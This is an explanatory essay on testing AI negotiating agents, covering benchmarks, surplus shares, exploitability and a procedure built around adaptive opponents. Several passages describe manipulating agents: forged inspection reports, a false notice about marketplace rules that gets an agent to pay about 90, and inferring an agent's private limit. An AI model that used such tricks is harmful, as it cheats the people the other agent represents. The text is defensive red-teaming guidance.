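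Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou (2024), cited by the FTC, found that consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market can personalise prices than when all or none can. A law that bans personalised pricing by supermarkets but not by the online shops that compete with them could create that situation.

If courts apply bans to haggling between agents, sellers will probably return to posted prices. Principals with capable agents would lose the discounts those agents could have won. People with weaker agents might gain, including any who would not have noticed that they were getting worse deals, as happened with some participants in Anthropic's office market.

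## Testing an agent before it bargains for anyone

The participants in Anthropic's office market who failed to notice their worse deals had more evidence about their agents than most principals get. In December 2025, Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same 69 people, belongings and instructions. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets, the one with the 186 deals, led to real exchanges. Participants saw all four sets of results and answered a survey about them before learning which market was real.

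The same item often sold in several markets, so Anthropic could compare its prices. Opus earned an estimated $2.68 more per item than Haiku when it was selling, and paid $2.45 less when it was buying. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20.

The participants' overall preferences barely reflected this difference. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. They were ranking whole bundles of goods, so a more appealing purchase could outweigh a worse price. Each person also had only five or six deals per market. If the prices of comparable deals vary with a standard deviation of $10 (an assumed figure), a buyer would need about 260 deals with each agent to detect a difference of $2.45 reliably.

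Tough instructions are no better a guide. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but those sellers had also asked for higher prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic allowed for this, the instruction had no significant effect. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard didn't pay less either.

The participants were volunteers from one company who traded with colleagues and spent $100 that their employer had given them. Nobody was trying to exploit their agents. Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained better, which would exaggerate the price differences.

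Both models came from Anthropic, and a ranking of one company's models may not hold when they face another company's. When Liang and Xu had the flagship models of three companies bargain with each other, Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27 percent of the surplus as a seller, and Google's Gemini kept 48 percent in the same role. Yet when each company's models bargained with copies of themselves, Qwen's buyers got 70 percent of the surplus on average and OpenAI's got 40 percent. A principal therefore has to test the agent it will use in the role that agent will play.

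### What benchmarks measure

The share of negotiations that end in a deal is the easiest result to count, but it no longer separates good agents from bad ones. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tested 18 models that ran a simulated business for a year. Of their 12,060 negotiations with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal. The benchmark also scored how much of each bargaining range the models kept. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 lowest at 0.60. A buyer that accepted every opening quote would have scored 0.50.

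An agent's share of the total surplus is more informative than how often it closes deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, five models from 2025 or earlier bargained with one another and with themselves, as both buyer and seller, in 15,000 negotiations over the same 600 listings. When a deal was possible, the models closed 86 to 98 percent of the time, but their shares of the surplus differed far more. OpenAI's o3 got 47 percent on average as a buyer and 77 percent as a seller, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 24 percent as a buyer, and only 12 percent when it bought from o3.

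The choice of goods also matters, because a test that uses only expensive items will make a weak buyer look better than it is. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 17 percent of the surplus when its price limit was in the lowest fifth and 30 percent when it was in the highest fifth, where there was more room for mistakes. The share kept by o3 stayed between 44 and 50 percent.

The same paper used its simulator to train two small Qwen3 models. Imitating a stronger model's negotiations roughly doubled their share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 restored the deal rate but reduced their share of the surplus. The researchers blame the reward, which treated walking away from a bad deal the same as accepting it. Developers can expect flaws in a training reward to show up in how the agent bargains.

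Agents can also be measured against the most that all the players could have gained together. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare 216 people with language models and with Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this one game that update their estimates of the other players after each response. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. Players traded coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everybody, and each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours.

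In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 percent of the possible gains and GPT-4o achieved 62 percent. Across all versions, the Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 percent. Although people and GPT-4o achieved similar gains, they traded very differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models often offered more, sometimes five for one, and copies of the same model readily accepted.

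Every group contained only one type of player, so anything one copy of GPT-4o gave away went to another copy, and the group's total did not fall. GPT-4o would probably have done badly if it had been as generous to a Bayesian agent, which asked for more chips than it offered. An agent's results against copies of itself are therefore a poor guide to how it will do against a tougher opponent. Both language models date from 2024, but this problem affects any test in which an agent plays only itself.

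### Beliefs about the other side

An agent might bargain badly because it misjudges the counterparty, or because it judges the counterparty correctly but makes poor offers. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, a test designed to distinguish these causes. The agent bargains with a program whose reservation price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) are hidden. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but cannot change them. In each round, the agent states its estimates of the three hidden facts along with its offer.

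Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, with the same random draws, against six types of counterpart. The table shows some of the results. The surplus column counts a failed deal as zero, and lower belief error is better.

| Agent | Deals closed when possible | Share of surplus | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 0.218 |
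| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.1% | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 0.247 |
| Simple rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9% | 38.7% | none stated |

Doubao closed the most deals of any model but got 17 percentage points less of the surplus than Claude Opus 4.6. Grok had the most accurate beliefs but got only a middling share. In another test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the mathematically correct estimate of its counterpart in every round. This narrowed the gap between its results and those of the best policy they could compute by just 1 percent. In their car negotiations, Cosentino and colleagues also found that knowing more did not necessarily mean profiting more.

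All 13 models also got a smaller share when the counterpart's messages gave reliable clues to its stance than when they gave few clues. The largest difference was 6.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

The scripted counterpart is good for diagnosis because any difference in results must come from the agent. But it does not learn about the agent between negotiations, so a weakness that none of the six types exploits will not appear in the scores.

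### How much an adapting counterparty can take

Exploitability measures what such tests leave out. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it as performance against the worst-case opponent. For a bargaining agent, a useful version is

exploitability = (the most a counterparty can earn by adapting to the agent) − (what it would earn against sound play).

*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the matching formula for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In that formula, sound play means an equilibrium, and the second term is what the opponent earns in that equilibrium. But in bargaining a failed deal hurts both sides, so a tester should also record what the principal loses. For example, GPT-5.2 lost more to the profit-seeking opponent built by Wang and colleagues than that opponent gained.

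An invented example shows how ordinary scores can mislead. A server is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 40, and sound play gives each side 20. The test uses three scripted sellers with fixed prices of 50, 60 and 70. Afterwards, a seller that has studied the agent makes a single offer.

| Buyer's agent | Deals with scripted sellers | Buyer's average surplus from them | Buyer's surplus from the adapted seller | Adapted seller's profit | Exploitability |
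|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts anything below 80 | 100% | 20 | 1 | 39 | 19 |
| Accepts anything below 80, and 95 if it sees an inspection report | 100% | 20 | −15 | 55 | 35 |
| Never pays more than 60 | 67% | 16.7 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The agent with the ceiling has the worst deal rate and average against the scripted sellers, but it is the only one an adapted seller cannot exploit. The other two agents' scores differ only when someone forges a report. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that testing game-playing agents against fixed opponents can reward agents that exploit those opponents' quirks but are fragile themselves.

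Averages over several opponents can hide the same weakness. In the tournament with o3, 200 of the listings had no price that suited both sides. Averaged over five buyers, GPT-4.1 agreed to sell at a loss in 2.3 percent of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.9 percent. Against o3, the rates were 11.5 and 9.5 percent. The negotiations with o3 account for both averages entirely, so neither seller made this mistake with the other four buyers, and it would not have shown up in a benchmark without o3.

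*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tests language models in auctions, markets and public goods games whose equilibria can be calculated. It compares the models with those equilibria and with rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much and gave in to extreme opening offers and pressure, even in simple games.

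Researchers can compute an agent's worst-case opponent exactly only in small games. In larger ones, they train an opponent against a frozen copy of the agent and measure how much the opponent wins. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The trained opponents won about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. A player who won every round by bidding successfully would have won 2 units per round. These figures are lower bounds on what a worst-case opponent could win, because a better search might find a stronger opponent.

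### How long the results last

Findings about particular models go out of date quickly. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues compared four models with human negotiators in *LLM Rationalis?* and concluded that better models did not negotiate better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues have since tested more than 30 models in over 5,000 games in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. They found that more capable agents raised joint gains and also took more from weaker opponents. A principal that keeps the same agent can therefore become easier to exploit when its counterparties upgrade theirs.

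Results also depend on market conditions. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers negotiated prices before a matching procedure paired them. One carrier agent, which had learned only from isolated negotiations, beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce. It found a customer in 62 percent of negotiations in a balanced market, but in only 16 percent when shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them.

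A second version, trained against rivals, kept finding customers but earned little, because the data it received in use differed from its training data. The researchers also tested nine open language models, one of which found a partner only 2.5 percent of the time because its answers kept exceeding the 90-second limit. Studying bargaining strategy alone would not have revealed either fault.

### A test procedure

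The principal should write the payoff as a formula before anyone reads a transcript. For the server, it could be the value minus the price, the fees and the cost of delay, with zero for no deal. The tests should include sellers whose costs are above the buyer's limit, so that leaving is sometimes the right result. They should also use invented limits to keep the principal's real ones out of the logs.

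Some benchmarks use scores fitted to people's preferences, such as the MERIT measure in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026). These scores can help evaluators judge an agent's manner, but they should not replace the payoff.

The tester must next choose a standard of sound play. In a simple game, this can be a calculated equilibrium. If that is impossible, the tester can use the best policy against a known simulator, as in TERMS-Bench, or a principle such as an even split. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues instead treat each model as a possible strategy and estimate which mixtures of models would be in equilibrium. The tester should always include a crude rule as well, such as accepting the first quote, because a language model that does no better than that is not worth its cost.

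The tester then freezes the agent and has an opponent adapt to it over a fixed, stated number of practice negotiations with a named model. The opponent should pursue only its own profit and have whatever a real counterparty could get, which usually includes a copy of the underlying model and may include past transcripts. If the agent will meet the same sellers repeatedly, the opponent should practise over whole series of deals, so it can discover tricks such as being generous for 300 rounds and then charging more.

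The opponent's practice results will overstate its skill. Suppose a search tries 60 sets of instructions for the opponent, all of which would earn 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 per negotiation. After ten negotiations each, the best set will appear to earn about 27 through luck. The tester should therefore measure the best set again in new negotiations. If the search was still finding more profitable instructions when the budget ran out, the real exploitability is probably higher than the estimate.

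The transcript audit described earlier shows whether a reader could infer the agent's private limit. A separate test shows how much that limit affects what the agent pays. The tester repeats each negotiation with limits of, say, 70, 80 and 90, keeping the goods, the seller's costs, the instructions and the random draws the same. Some movement in the price is normal. Under the sealed-offer formula, a buyer whose value rises by 10 offers 6.7 more and pays 3.3 more. If the price rose by 8 or 9, the seller would be taking nearly everything the buyer gains from the higher limit.

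After each fix, the tester needs a new opponent adapted to the fixed agent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for programs that play the board game Go far better than any human but lose to certain simple tricks. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but new opponents trained against the defences beat all three, mostly with variations on the old attacks. The earlier opponents are still useful for checking that a later change has not made the agent vulnerable to them again.

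### When to stop testing

Before seeing any results, the principal should set the pass marks and decide how many negotiations to run. Testers are tempted to stop as soon as the results look good. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated a leaderboard where evaluators did this using ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals. In 61 percent of cases, the evaluators announced a difference that did not exist.

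A confidence sequence avoids the problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each negotiation, built so that the chance of any of them missing the true average stays below a chosen level. In the version that Li and colleagues mainly use, which is approximate for small samples, the margin after t negotiations is

s × √[ 2(tρ² + 1) / (t²ρ²) × ln( √(tρ² + 1) / α ) ],

where s is the standard deviation of the results so far, α is the acceptable chance of error, and ρ is a constant that the tester fixes in advance. With s at 10, α at 0.05 and ρ at 0.2, the margin after 200 negotiations is 2.1, compared with 1.4 for an ordinary interval. In return for the wider margin, the tester may look at any time and stop at any time. The guarantee assumes that neither side is changing, so the count should start after the opponent has finished adapting.

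A test needs fewer trials when luck has less effect on the results. In poker, Li and colleagues subtracted the estimated effect of random events from each result, which cut the variance by a factor of 54 in the median case. Someone testing a bargaining agent can get part of this benefit by giving every version of the agent the same goods, costs and random draws, and comparing the results pair by pair.

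Each time an agent is fixed and retested, it gets another chance to pass by luck. If ten bad versions each independently have a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. The tester can limit the number of attempts in advance and divide the acceptable risk of passing a bad version among them.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A company wants an agent to buy used servers that are worth 80 to it and cost sellers 40. It takes an even split, 20 for each side, as sound play, and sets four pass marks:

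- an average surplus of at least 18 with a panel of scripted sellers;
- exploitability of at most 4, even at the top of the confidence interval;
- a price rise of at most 3.3 when the limit rises by 10;
- no purchase above the limit.

The test allows up to five versions of the agent, with an error of 1 percent for each. Each version faces a new adaptive seller, which gets 600 practice negotiations before the 400 that count.

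| | Original agent | Code blocks prices above 80 | Code also sets a ceiling of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with scripted sellers | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Buyer's surplus with scripted sellers | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Profit of the seller adapted to the previous version | none | 12 | 3 |
| Profit of the newly adapted seller | 47 | 36 | 21.6 |
| Buyer's surplus with the newly adapted seller | −9 | 3 | 17.6 |
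| Exploitability | 27 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Price rise when the limit rises by 10 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

The company would have approved the original agent if it had tested it only against the scripted sellers, where the agent closed almost every deal and got slightly more than an even split. But the adapted seller found that a false notice about the marketplace's rules persuaded the agent to pay about 90.

Blocking prices above 80 stopped the losses. The old seller's profit fell to 12, less than it would earn against an agent that bargained soundly. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that the problem was solved. But the new seller stopped using false notices, learned to infer the agent's limit from its concessions, and charged about 77.

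For the third version, the company removed the limit from the negotiating model and set a ceiling of 62, slightly above the going rate of 60. The new seller's best strategy was to ask 62 every time, which succeeded in 98 percent of negotiations. With ρ at 0.2, the confidence interval for exploitability runs from 1.0 to 2.1, so the agent passes. However, the ceiling loses one deal in ten with the scripted sellers. Those deals would have closed at about 70, so losing one costs the company a surplus of 10, which averages to 1 per negotiation.

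When the company records that the agent passed, it should also record how many practice negotiations the test used, because a seller who runs 60,000 might find a weakness that 600 did not reveal. It should repeat the tests when it changes the agent's model, instructions or tools, and when the market price changes, since a ceiling of 62 would block most purchases if servers started selling for 70. If no version had passed within five attempts, the company could still have used the agent to choose servers and bought them at posted prices.
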